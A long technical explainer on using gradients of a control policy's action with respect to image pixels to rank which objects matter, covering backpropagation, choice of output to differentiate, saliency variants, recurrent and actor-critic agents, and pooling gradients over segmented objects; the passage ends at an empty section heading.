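# Policy-to-pixel gradients as a guide to which parts of an image matter for control

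## What does it mean for part of an image to matter to a policy?

A policy-to-pixel gradient measures how an agent's action would change if one pixel of its input image changed slightly. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated animal or a program that plays a video game, as long as a neural network takes in the image and outputs the action. Computing the gradient for every pixel produces a map of the image, and averaging the map over each visible object produces a ranking of the objects. Researchers have used such rankings to explain agents, to decide what an agent's internal model of its surroundings should learn, to train agents that still work when the scenery changes, and to find clutter in a robot's view. The ranking takes little computation, but it is easy to read too much into it because "this object matters" can mean several different things.

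Most of the difficulty appears in a small scene where a robot arm in a toy kitchen is told to put a carrot on a yellow plate, with an orange and a blue towel also in view. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, ran this task on a real arm, with a knife, a green cup and a donut also on the counter. They studied the clutter because it makes robots fail at tasks they otherwise manage.

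### The agent and how it learns

The camera image is the agent's observation, the information it receives about its surroundings. This information is usually incomplete (the towel may be hiding a spoon). The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over several actions. For the kitchen arm, an action is a list of seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. For a game-playing agent, an action is a choice among a few button presses. Large robot policies that take a written instruction along with the camera images are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

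A policy can learn in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they go well, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, often a person steering the robot. Either way, the network may learn to rely on parts of the image that it shouldn't, because they happened to correlate with reward or with the expert's next action during training.

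Reinforcement learning usually also uses a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from here on if it keeps following its policy, normally with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. *Understanding RL Vision* analyzes an agent for the platform game CoinRun, where the only reward is a coin at the end of the level, so the value function amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing. Agents with both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) are called actor-critic agents, and the two functions often share most of one network.

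Both outputs have gradients with respect to the pixels, and the two gradient maps need not agree. If the towel covers the plate, the critic's estimate may drop because the carrot is less likely to end up where it should, but the arm's first movement towards the carrot could stay the same.

### Gradients, segments and distractors

Suppose the policy is about to move the gripper 20 millimetres to the left. Someone brightens a single pixel on the orange by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the planned movement becomes 20.01 millimetres. The gradient for that pixel is then about 0.01 millimetres per step. It measures how the action would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Its sign gives the direction of the change and its size gives the strength, though most maps keep only the size.

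A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 such values, but nobody has to nudge them one at a time. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training neural networks, delivers all of them in a single backward pass. In training it yields the effect of each of the network's internal weights. Here the weights stay fixed and it yields the effect of each pixel. (This is a common source of confusion, since "policy gradient" in a reinforcement learning textbook nearly always means a gradient with respect to the weights.)

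A gradient describes the effect of only slight changes to an image. It is a straight-line approximation to the network around one particular image, as a tangent approximates a curve around one point. It can be exactly right there and still predict poorly what would happen if the whole orange vanished. It is also specific to one moment. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts explanations by whether they concern an agent's whole policy, a stretch of its behaviour or a single action, and a pixel-gradient map belongs in the last group. A map made while the arm is reaching for the carrot may not resemble one made while it is lowering the carrot onto the plate.

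Gradients of individual pixels are noisy, and people want to know which objects matter, such as the towel. Segmentation divides an image into regions that ideally correspond to objects and stores each region as a mask, which marks the region's pixels. Pretrained segmentation models can do this without any information about the robot. The object score is the average size of the gradient inside a mask.

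A distractor is visible content that has no bearing on which action is best. Hancock and colleagues chose clutter that would not change the path the arm had to follow, which is a good practical test. Whether something is a distractor depends on the task and the layout. If the arm is told to fetch the orange, the carrot becomes the distractor. If the arm is reaching for the carrot and the orange is in the way, the orange is an obstacle that the policy should take into account.

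### Three meanings of "matters"

Local sensitivity is how much the policy's output changes when a region of the image changes very slightly. Reliance is how much the policy's behaviour changes when someone removes, replaces or moves the region. Task relevance is whether good control requires the information in the region, whether or not the current policy uses it.

Local sensitivity, reliance and task relevance call for different kinds of evidence. Differentiating the network gives local sensitivity. Testing reliance requires an intervention. *VLA-Trace* (2026), for instance, describes replacing the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in the camera image and then letting the policy act on the edited image. No measurement on the policy can establish task relevance, which requires knowledge of the task. Hancock and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that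 takes images and text, to list the things in the kitchen that the instruction did not involve.

A policy can respond to objects the task does not need, such as the towel. Hancock and colleagues blurred the irrelevant objects one by one and measured how far the planned actions shifted. In one trial, blurring the towel, the orange or the donut shifted the actions past their threshold, while blurring the knife or the cup did not. Blurring a whole towel is a large change, so this is evidence about reliance, but small changes to irrelevant parts of an image can also shift the actions. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, give a plausible reason. If a background never changes during training, the policy never has to learn to tolerate changes in it, so its gradient there can be large even though the background is useless. The same could happen with a towel that hung on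 the same hook in every demonstration.

The opposite case, in which the policy ignores something it should respond to, is more worrying. Suppose a glass stands in front of the carrot and no training example contained a glass. The policy may drive the gripper straight into it. The gradient on the glass could be close to zero, and the object ranking would then put it last, although it is the one thing that should have changed the action. *Understanding RL Vision* reports a deliberate version of this. Editing the CoinRun agent's weights to make it partly blind to buzzsaws raised the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76%, although the saws were no more dangerous than before. The problem also occurs without deliberate editing. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found Ms. Pac-Man agents that did not track the ghosts they needed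 to avoid. They noticed that being caught by a ghost carried a reward of zero, so the agents had little to learn from.

A policy can also rely on part of an image while having little local sensitivity to it. It may detect the carrot so reliably that a slightly different shade of orange doesn't change the action. The gradient on the carrot is then small, even though the arm would have no target without it.

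A policy can also rely on regions that look irrelevant to the task. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) presents gradient-based maps of robot models that highlight the corners of the image, where nothing related to the task is happening. Its explanation is that vision transformers, the type of network involved, store information about the whole scene in patches with little content, and that the model uses this stored information. If so, the maps correctly show which regions the policy relies on, but they don't help locate a task object such as the carrot.

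Published work easily shifts between these meanings. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot's action relies more strongly on the pixels of the target object, but answered with a gradient that identifies what "locally influences the action output", which is different from reliance. They also masked the object and measured the change inside the network, which is closer to measuring reliance but does not test behaviour. In *See like a Robot*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find where small input changes affect the predicted motion, then tested behaviour by masking the target and the robot in the policy's 3D input and counting how often the task still succeeded.

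The action may also be the wrong thing to look at. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that finding the inputs behind an action explains the neural network more than it explains the agent, whose purpose is reward. For example, a shadow might make the arm switch from one good grip on the carrot to an equally good one, which changes the action but not the outcome. The argument seems right, and it is another reason not to treat a large gradient as a sign of importance to the task.

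### The decisions at stake

The gradient measures only local sensitivity, so anyone who uses it as a guide is assuming something about reliance or task relevance. The assumption depends on the decision they are using the gradient to make.

A world model is a network trained to predict future observations and rewards, so that an agent can practise on simulated experience. Its capacity is limited, and if it is trained to reconstruct the entire image, it may use that capacity on details such as the weave of a towel. Hutson and colleagues weight the reconstruction errors by object score, so that mistakes on high-scoring objects count more. This assumes that a good policy would need whatever the current policy is sensitive to. Early in training, the policy is bad and its gradients are close to random, which is one reason Hutson and colleagues keep a small uniform weight on every pixel.

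Another decision is which pixels to mask or alter while a policy is training. If the towel changes colour a thousand times and the carrot stays the same, the policy should learn to ignore the towel. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) belongs to this line of work, which aims to keep a policy relying on the relevant regions when the scenery changes. The assumption is that regions with low saliency are safe to scramble. This is wrong for a policy that overlooks the glass, because scrambling the glass removes whatever chance the policy had of learning to avoid it.

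Mistakes matter more when a robot's view is edited while it runs, because an object removed from the image is still on the counter. Hancock and colleagues remove or recolour a region only if GPT-4o lists it as irrelevant to the task and perturbing it changes the policy's actions. This separates relevance to the task from influence on the policy, which most uses of saliency do not. They measure influence with perturbations rather than gradients because they consider gradient methods brittle.

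Knowing which parts of an image matter can also help people decide whether to trust a trained agent. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents by imitation on game images with a few extra "hint pixels" that revealed an expert's preferred move. These agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not distinguish them from agents trained without hints by watching them play. Saliency maps, made by blurring small patches of the image, showed that the agents relied on the hint pixels. This revealed a problem because a person looking at the maps already knew that those pixels should not determine the move. Conclusions are harder to draw about less obvious features. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent, then testing them by changing the state of the game itself.

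### How the method developed

The method began with image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient of the score for a class such as "dog" to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on that score. This produces a saliency map, an image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a network's output. They credited a similar technique to a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues. The main alternative appeared a month earlier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covered parts of the picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Scores obtained by blurring, masking or replacing a region are now called perturbation saliency.

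Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought gradient maps to game-playing agents. Their network had one stream for the value of a situation and another for the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice. In the driving game Enduro, the value stream's map highlighted the score and the road, particularly the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage stream's map was nearly empty on a clear road but showed strong gradients when a car was immediately ahead. The paper used these maps to illustrate the design and did not test them as explanations. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) still inspects agents through the gradients of their value and policy outputs. Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps hard to read, so they blurred patches of the image instead.

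In 2018, Iyer and colleagues located game objects by template matching and masked them one at a time, which is perturbation saliency for whole objects. In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues used the gradient of a value function to decide which errors of a learned model should count most, though not for images. Hutson and colleagues combined these ideas in 2024. They took the gradient of the policy with respect to the pixels, averaged it within segmented objects, and used the result to train a world model. They chose the policy over the value function because they expected choosing an action to require subtler information than estimating value. For example, a runner can tell from a very crude image that it has fallen over, but it needs to know the distance between its foot and the ground to take the next step.

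Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to find the outline of an object, feeding their maps to a segmentation algorithm as a starting point. Hutson and colleagues do the reverse, using outlines from a pretrained model to clean up the gradients. Zhao and colleagues combine outlines and gradients in much the same way for VLAs, computing the fraction of the total gradient that falls inside the mask of the object the robot is supposed to handle.

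## How is the gradient from an action to the pixels computed?

A backward pass starts from a single number, but most policies output several. The kitchen arm's action has seven numbers, and a game-playing agent outputs a probability for every button. The choice of which number to differentiate can reverse the ranking of the objects.

### One pass forward and one pass back

The computation begins with a forward pass, in which the network turns the image into an action layer by layer and stores the intermediate values. For example, an image might have two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the network might have two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 0.8 and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) = 0. The action is then a = 3h₁ + 5h₂ = 2.4. The max(0, ·) operation, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero.

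The backward pass multiplies derivatives along each path from the action to a pixel. A slight rise in h₁ raises the action by three times as much, and a slight rise in x₁ raises h₁ by twice as much, so the gradient for x₁ is 3 × 2 = 6. For x₂ it is 3 × (−1) = −3. h₂ contributes nothing to either gradient, despite its large weight, because it is off and a slight change to either pixel won't turn it on.

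The same rule applies in real networks, which have millions of connections. Simonyan and colleagues describe how it works in image networks. A convolutional layer passes the gradient back by convolving it with the flipped filter. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, passes the gradient back only to the position that held that value.

Most maps then use only the absolute values, here 6 and 3. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per channel, which have to be combined into one score. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three absolute values, while others take their average. For channel gradients of 0.3, −0.3 and 0, the largest is 0.3 and the average is 0.2. Adding the signed gradients would give 0, so the absolute values have to be taken before combining the channels.

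Game-playing agents often receive the last few frames stacked together so that they can detect motion, and the gradient then includes a separate map for each frame. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) mostly displayed the map for the latest frame. They point out that averaging signed gradients across frames would make them cancel. This is plausible for an agent that estimates a ball's speed by subtracting its old position from its new one.

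When Rosynski and colleagues rescaled each frame's map separately, the video flickered. Using a single scale for the whole video gave smoother maps and showed which moments had weak gradients. Comparing an object's score between moments requires this common scale, because separate scaling makes a faint map look as strong as an intense one.

### Which number to differentiate

The complete set of derivatives is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each input. The entry in row j and column i is ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ, the effect of pixel value i on action component j. For the kitchen arm, the matrix has seven rows and a column for every colour value in the image. One backward pass yields one row, or one weighted sum of rows, so the full matrix takes seven passes. Most methods reduce the action to one number first, so they need only one backward pass.

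Hutson and colleagues add up the components of the policy's average action and differentiate the sum. This is cheap, but effects of opposite sign cancel. Consider a policy with two action components:

a₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

a₂ = −2x₁ + x₂

The sum of the two components is 2x₂, so its gradient is 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The gradient for x₁ is 0 because brightening x₁ moves the components equally far in opposite directions, and the changes cancel. Each component still moves twice as far as it does when x₂ is brightened by the same amount. The Jacobian's columns have lengths √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 for x₁ and √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 for x₂, so x₁ ranks above x₂ by column length.

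For a simulated animal, x₁ might bend one joint while straightening another. Exact cancellation is unlikely across every pixel of an object, but partial cancellation could lower some objects' scores much more than others'. The sum also depends on which direction of each joint's movement is defined as positive, which is arbitrary. If the second joint's direction were reversed, the sum would be 4x₁ and x₂ would appear to have no influence, although the animal would move the same way.

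Column lengths don't have this problem, but they depend on units. If an arm moves in millimetres and rotates in radians, the millimetres will dominate unless the components are put on a common scale, such as the usual range of each.

Zhao and colleagues choose a different number for VLAs, which often plan a "chunk" of several future actions at once. They average the actions in the chunk to get a vector u, then project u onto its own direction, u/‖u‖, which they hold fixed during the backward pass. The number they differentiate is therefore the length of the average action. (Holding the direction fixed makes almost no difference. A slight turn moves a unit vector at right angles to itself, so it doesn't affect the projection to first order.)

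This measures whether changing a pixel makes the planned movement larger or smaller, but it misses changes of direction. If the gripper is about to move 20 millimetres to the left, a pixel that would only add a small forward movement scores zero, though that movement might decide whether the gripper reaches the carrot. Averaging over the chunk also hides a movement out and back, because the two cancel.

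*GRAF-VLA* deals with policies based on diffusion or flow matching, which start with random numbers in place of the actions and refine them over several denoising steps, using the image features at each step. It sums the squared lengths of the network's outputs over these steps, of which there are 32 in its experiments. It cuts the link from each step to the next, so that one backward pass covers all of them as separate branches.

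Because of the cut, the gradient misses any effect a pixel has on the final action by changing an early step that then alters the later ones. Two refinements that cancel each other also both count, even though the final action stays the same. The method uses gradients to weight the network's attention to 256 image patches per camera view, then enlarges the result to the size of the image, rather than carrying the gradient back to individual pixels.

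Applied to the two-component policy above, these choices give the following gradient sizes for x₁ and x₂:

| Number differentiated | Image with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Image with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the components | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Projection on the action's own direction | 2.53 and 0.63 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Squared length of the action | 16 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Each component separately, combined as column lengths | 2.83 and 1.41 | 2.83 and 1.41 |

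The policy is linear, so each pixel has the same effect on the action in every image. But the projection and the squared length rank the pixels differently in the two images. In the second image, both components of the action equal 1. Brightening x₁ raises one component as much as it lowers the other, which changes the action's direction but not its length.

If there is enough compute for the extra passes, the column lengths seem the safest default for a policy with a few action components. A single number makes more sense for a specific question, such as which pixels would make the gripper close.

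### Logits, probabilities and the shift problem

An agent that picks one of several buttons usually computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If zᵢ is the logit of action i, the action's probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). One can differentiate either zᵢ or pᵢ with respect to the pixels.

Logits have a serious flaw here, because their gradients can change while the action probabilities stay the same. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that this amount can be any function g of the image, and that adding it changes every logit's gradient by the gradient of g.

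If the logits for "left" and "right" are 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding five times the towel's brightness to both logits leaves the agent's behavior unchanged in every scene, but it gives the gradient of the "left" logit a large component on the towel. A logit map could therefore rank the towel first even though it has no effect on what the agent does.

The logarithm of the chosen action's probability avoids this. For a chosen action k, its gradient is

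∇ log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ

The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Any component common to all the logit gradients appears in both terms and cancels. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider the extreme case where a pixel changes every logit by the same amount. The logit gradient can then be arbitrarily large even though the probability gradient is zero.

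It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary trained networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with an image classifier that was deliberately altered so that a logit-based map meant to locate a soccer ball changed radically while the classifier's probabilities stayed the same. Nothing in training prevents such shifts, and *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that nothing pushes them to relate systematically to the image.

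Yet the logit gradients of normal classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also reflect how typical an image is of each class. When they trained a classifier to strengthen this property, its gradient maps improved, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what makes the image look typical of a class, which is different from what makes the classifier choose that class over the others.

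Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because they were also generating images that maximised a class score, and a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. For an agent, this is a reason to use probabilities, because an action is chosen only if it beats the alternatives. Greydanus and colleagues used logits in their blurring method because the maps came out sharper. Their score squares the change in every logit, so it also counts shifts shared by all the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy in tests of this kind.

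The gradients of log-probabilities shrink as the agent becomes confident. With two actions, the gradient of log p₁ is p₂ times the difference between the two logit gradients. At 99.9% confidence, that factor is 0.001. Every pixel in an image is scaled by the same factor, so the pixels' ranking doesn't change, but comparisons between moments become misleading. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. For an agent, the difference between the logits of the best and second-best actions looks like a better compromise, because any shift shared by both logits cancels and confidence doesn't shrink the gradient.

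For continuous actions, many policies output the mean μ and spread σ of a bell curve for each action component. The derivative of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ². If the robot takes the mean action, a equals μ, and the part of the gradient that passes through the mean is zero for every pixel. If the robot samples its action, the map depends on which action it drew. Differentiating the mean itself with respect to the pixels avoids both problems.

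### Variants of the gradient

Several methods modify the plain gradient to reduce noise or to come closer to measuring a pixel's contribution. In the table, s is the number being differentiated, gᵢ(x) is the derivative of s with respect to pixel value i at image x, and one pass means a forward pass followed by a backward pass.

| Method | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gᵢ(x) | 1 pass |
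| Gradient times input | xᵢ · gᵢ(x) | 1 pass |
| SmoothGrad | average of gᵢ(x + ε) over n samples of random noise ε | n passes |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of gᵢ(b + t(x − b)) for t from 0 to 1 | m passes for m values of t |
| Guided backpropagation | gᵢ(x), but with negative signals removed at every ReLU on the way back | 1 pass |
| Grad-CAM | max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is feature map k and αₖ is the average of ∂s/∂Aₖ over its positions | 1 forward pass and part of a backward pass |

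Gradient times input estimates how much a pixel contributes to the output, compared with a pixel value of zero. A pixel encoded as zero scores zero whatever its gradient, so if black is encoded as zero, a black obstacle in front of the robot gets no score. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that give identical outputs, one with pixels encoded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradient times input produced different maps for the two classifiers, whereas plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced the same maps. GRAF-VLA applies gradient times input only to the robot's own state, a list of eight numbers.

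Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b, often all black, to the real image x, then multiply each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline. With enough steps along the path, the scores add up to s(x) − s(b). Averaging can detect a pixel's effect even if that effect has levelled off by the time the path reaches the real image. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero.

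SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image, which suppresses fluctuations that appear at one exact input but not at nearby ones. With 50 copies, it takes 50 times as long as a plain gradient. This is acceptable for explaining one decision, but Hutson and colleagues needed a map for every image in every training batch and found both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients infeasible.

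The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at each ReLU that was off, and guided backpropagation also blocks it at each ReLU where the signal is negative. If the action in the two-pixel network had been a = −3h₁, the plain gradients would be −6 and 3. Guided backpropagation would block the −3 at h₁ and return zero for both pixels, though both affect the action. Its output is no longer the action's derivative, so it can't predict how much the action would change.

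Rosynski and colleagues found plain gradients noisy in the games Breakout and Seaquest and judged guided backpropagation the clearest and most stable method. They based this on how the maps looked, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a chosen convolutional layer. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Later layers give coarser maps. Rosynski and colleagues got their best results from the first convolutional layer, but even there the method failed to highlight Seaquest's oxygen bar.

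### Policies with a memory

A stack of frames covers only a moment, and many tasks require a longer memory. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) explains that when the observation is incomplete, the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. To handle this, recurrent networks keep a latent state, a list of numbers that they update at every step. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as such a network learns to estimate values, its latent state tracks the probabilities of hidden facts that matter for good control.

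DreamerV3, the agent that Hutson and colleagues modified, computes a memory hₜ at each step from the previous memory, the previous image code zₜ₋₁ and the previous action. It computes the code zₜ from hₜ and the current image xₜ, and the policy reads both hₜ and zₜ. The current image therefore affects the action through zₜ. The previous image affects it through zₜ₋₁ and then hₜ, and older images affect it through longer chains of codes and memories.

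A backward pass that stops at the current image measures only how the current pixels affect the action. If a towel has just fallen over the carrot, the arm may still reach for the carrot's remembered position, but a map of the current image can't highlight the carrot because it is no longer visible. Continuing the backward pass through earlier steps produces a map for each past frame. This requires storing the intermediate values for all those frames, so memory use grows with the length of the history.

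DreamerV3 draws zₜ at random from a set of discrete codes. Because a random draw has no useful derivative, the agent passes the gradient back as though the drawn code were the probabilities it was drawn from. The pixel gradient is therefore an estimate that varies with the draw.

Greydanus and colleagues studied recurrent agents but blurred only the current frame. As the ball approached in Pong, their map highlighted the agent's own paddle but almost nothing on the ball. They attributed this to the ball's predictable motion. The agent could have been following the ball from memory, so the map is no evidence that the ball was unimportant. When they shrank the agent's memory values by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called this result preliminary, because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that point.

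### Actor and critic gradients

The critic's gradient shows which pixels affect the agent's expected future reward, while the actor's shows which pixels affect its next action. Greydanus and colleagues found that the two can focus on different parts of the image in Space Invaders, though they made their maps by blurring parts of the image rather than computing gradients. The actor's map highlighted the next alien to shoot while the critic's map still highlighted one that the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map shifted to the new target once the agent had fired and was about to receive a reward.

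A Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a particular action now. Wang and colleagues write it as the value of the situation plus the advantage of the action. After they trained a standard network on Seaquest, the average value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, so the top two actions shared nearly all of their Q-value. A Q-value map may therefore mostly show what makes the situation good, although the gradients need not divide in the same proportion. Subtracting one action's Q-value from another's removes the shared part.

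For their Enduro maps, Wang and colleagues computed the absolute gradient of the value, |∇V|, for one of their network's two streams and the absolute gradient of the best action's advantage for the other. The advantage map has a weakness similar to that of logits. The network subtracts the average advantage before using the stream's output, so anything common to all the actions' advantages has no effect on the Q-values, but a gradient taken before the subtraction still includes it.

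Separate maps can also reveal faults that don't show in the score. Rosynski and colleagues had an agent that scored over 3,000 points despite errors in its code. Its advantage gradients looked normal, but its value gradients were strong and chaotic. This led them to find a wrongly connected layer and a faulty merge in the value stream.

One could also combine actor and critic by weighting each action component by its effect on the Q-value, ∂Q/∂aⱼ. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* uses this weighting to train a policy. As a saliency measure, it would discount changes in action that don't affect the reward, such as a switch between two equally good grips. But as the policy improves, every pixel's score approaches zero, because the Q-value peaks at the best action and small changes in action there have almost no effect on it.

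Hutson and colleagues compared the policy gradient with the value gradient as weights for a world model. They used a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, and left out averaging over objects and their other additions. The value gradient scored higher with a distracting background (446 against 379), and the policy gradient scored higher with a plain one (418 against 382). Each score is an average of three runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either gradient.

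## How do pixel gradients become a score for each object?

A raw gradient map is usually speckled, with strong pixels next to weak ones on the same object and a few strong pixels in empty background. Averaging the gradients within each object makes the map easier to read and gives each object a score. The ranking of the objects depends on how the averaging treats signs, sizes and outlines.

### Where the speckle comes from

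Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivative fluctuates sharply at very small scales. They added a tiny amount of noise to a photograph in small steps. A person could not tell the last image from the first, and the classifier labelled every image correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly. The gradient for a single image therefore depends partly on details that don't affect the classifier's decision.

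They offered this as a conjecture. The network may instead depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the speckle is accurate and smoothing it away would be a mistake.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, give a reason to expect such fluctuations in deep networks. The gradient sums contributions from every path through the network whose ReLUs are all on, and different inputs turn on different ReLUs. In their analysis, each input turns on half the ReLUs in a layer, and a typical second input turns on only half of those same ReLUs. Over L layers, the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common falls to 1/2ᴸ. The correlation between their gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 with ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make the correlation fall much more slowly when the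 network also rescales its layers suitably.

These results describe networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink during training. The results also concern how a gradient changes from one input to another, rather than how it differs between neighbouring pixels in one image. They make noisy maps unsurprising but don't show how noisy a trained policy's map will be.

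Pooling the gradients of an object's pixels helps if the pixels share some real influence on the action and their gradients fluctuate differently. Averaging over 200 pixels with independent fluctuations would reduce the scatter by a factor of √200, or about 14. The actual reduction is smaller because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters, so their gradients fluctuate together.

SmoothGrad gets a similar benefit but needs many passes through the network, while pooling uses the pixels of a single map. When Hutson and colleagues added segmentation to their training, it slowed only from 5.9 to 5.0 frames per second. However, pooling assumes that every pixel of an object matters equally.

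### From masks to weights

Hutson and colleagues call their method Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP). It starts with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a pretrained network that outlines whatever lies at a given point in an image. PSP prompts SAM with a grid of 256 points, one every four pixels in each direction on the team's 64-by-64-pixel images. *Segment Anything* (2023) used a grid of 1,024 points, plus zoomed-in crops, to generate masks for its own dataset.

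Many grid points land on the same object, and some of the resulting masks are poor. PSP filters the masks by SAM's estimate of how closely each one overlaps the true object and by a stability score, which measures how little the mask changes if the cutoff for including a pixel moves. Non-maximum suppression then removes near-duplicates. All pixels that no mask covers go into one leftover mask.

The standard way to remove duplicate masks compares the boxes around them, so the remaining masks can still overlap. *Segment Anything Model for Grain Characterization in Hard Drive Design* (2024) adds a stricter filter for this reason. PSP's formula requires each pixel to belong to a single segment, and Hutson and colleagues list the assumption that each pixel belongs to a single object as one of the method's limitations.

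Next, PSP clips the gradient map at its 99th percentile, lowering any larger values to that level. This stops a few exploding gradients from dominating an object's average. Smilkov and colleagues found the same cap sufficient for displaying maps, which a few extreme pixels could otherwise make almost entirely black.

If pixel i belongs to segment S, its weight is the mean absolute gradient in that segment:

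Wᵢ = (1/|S|) Σⱼ |∂a/∂xⱼ|, for all pixels j in S

Here |S| is the number of pixels in the segment and a is the sum of the action components. PSP rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the N pixels of the image, then mixes them with a uniform weight:

W′ᵢ = N · Wᵢ / Σⱼ Wⱼ, with the sum over the whole image

W″ᵢ = αW′ᵢ + (1 − α), with α = 0.9

Even a pixel with no gradient keeps a weight of 0.1. In the rare case where all gradients are zero, PSP sets every weight to 1. When training the world model, PSP multiplies each pixel's squared reconstruction error by its final weight.

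### Mean or sum

The choice between the mean and the sum can decide which region comes first. Consider a 64 by 64 image with an agent of 200 pixels and a background of 3,896 pixels:

| | Agent | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sum of absolute gradients | 10 | 39 |
| Weight after rescaling | 4.18 | 0.84 |
| Weight after mixing | 3.86 | 0.85 |
| Share of the total under uniform weights | 4.9% | 95.1% |
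| Share of the total under PSP weights | 18.9% | 81.1% |

The agent scores higher on the mean, by 5 to 1, but the background scores higher on the sum, by about 39 to 10. The mean measures how strongly a typical pixel in the region affects the action. The sum estimates how far the action could move if every pixel in the region shifted by one small step in the most effective direction. A large background can have a large sum even if each pixel has little effect, because it has so many pixels.

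The mean is the natural choice for a world model because the reconstruction error already adds up over pixels. Multiplying a segment's mean by its number of pixels gives back its sum, so pooling evens out the weights within each segment without moving any from the background to the agent. Before mixing, the agent gets 20.4% of the total weight with or without pooling. The rise in its share from 4.9% to about 19% therefore comes from the gradients themselves, and the background still has four fifths of the weight.

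Some robotics work scores objects with sums. *OGAM* (2026), a method for monitoring VLAs, spreads a total of 1 over the image's patches according to gradient-weighted attention. An object's score is the sum of each patch's value times the fraction of the patch that the object's mask covers. If attention were even, a kitchen counter that filled half the image would score 0.5, so a large share is informative only when compared with the object's size. Dividing the agent's 20.4% share of the gradient by its 4.9% share of the image gives about 4.18, which is its PSP weight after rescaling.

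Object size distorts the comparison less when the images stay the same. *STAR* compares the target object's share of the gradient with and without its steering method on the same samples, so a large target has the same advantage both times.

### Why the sign matters

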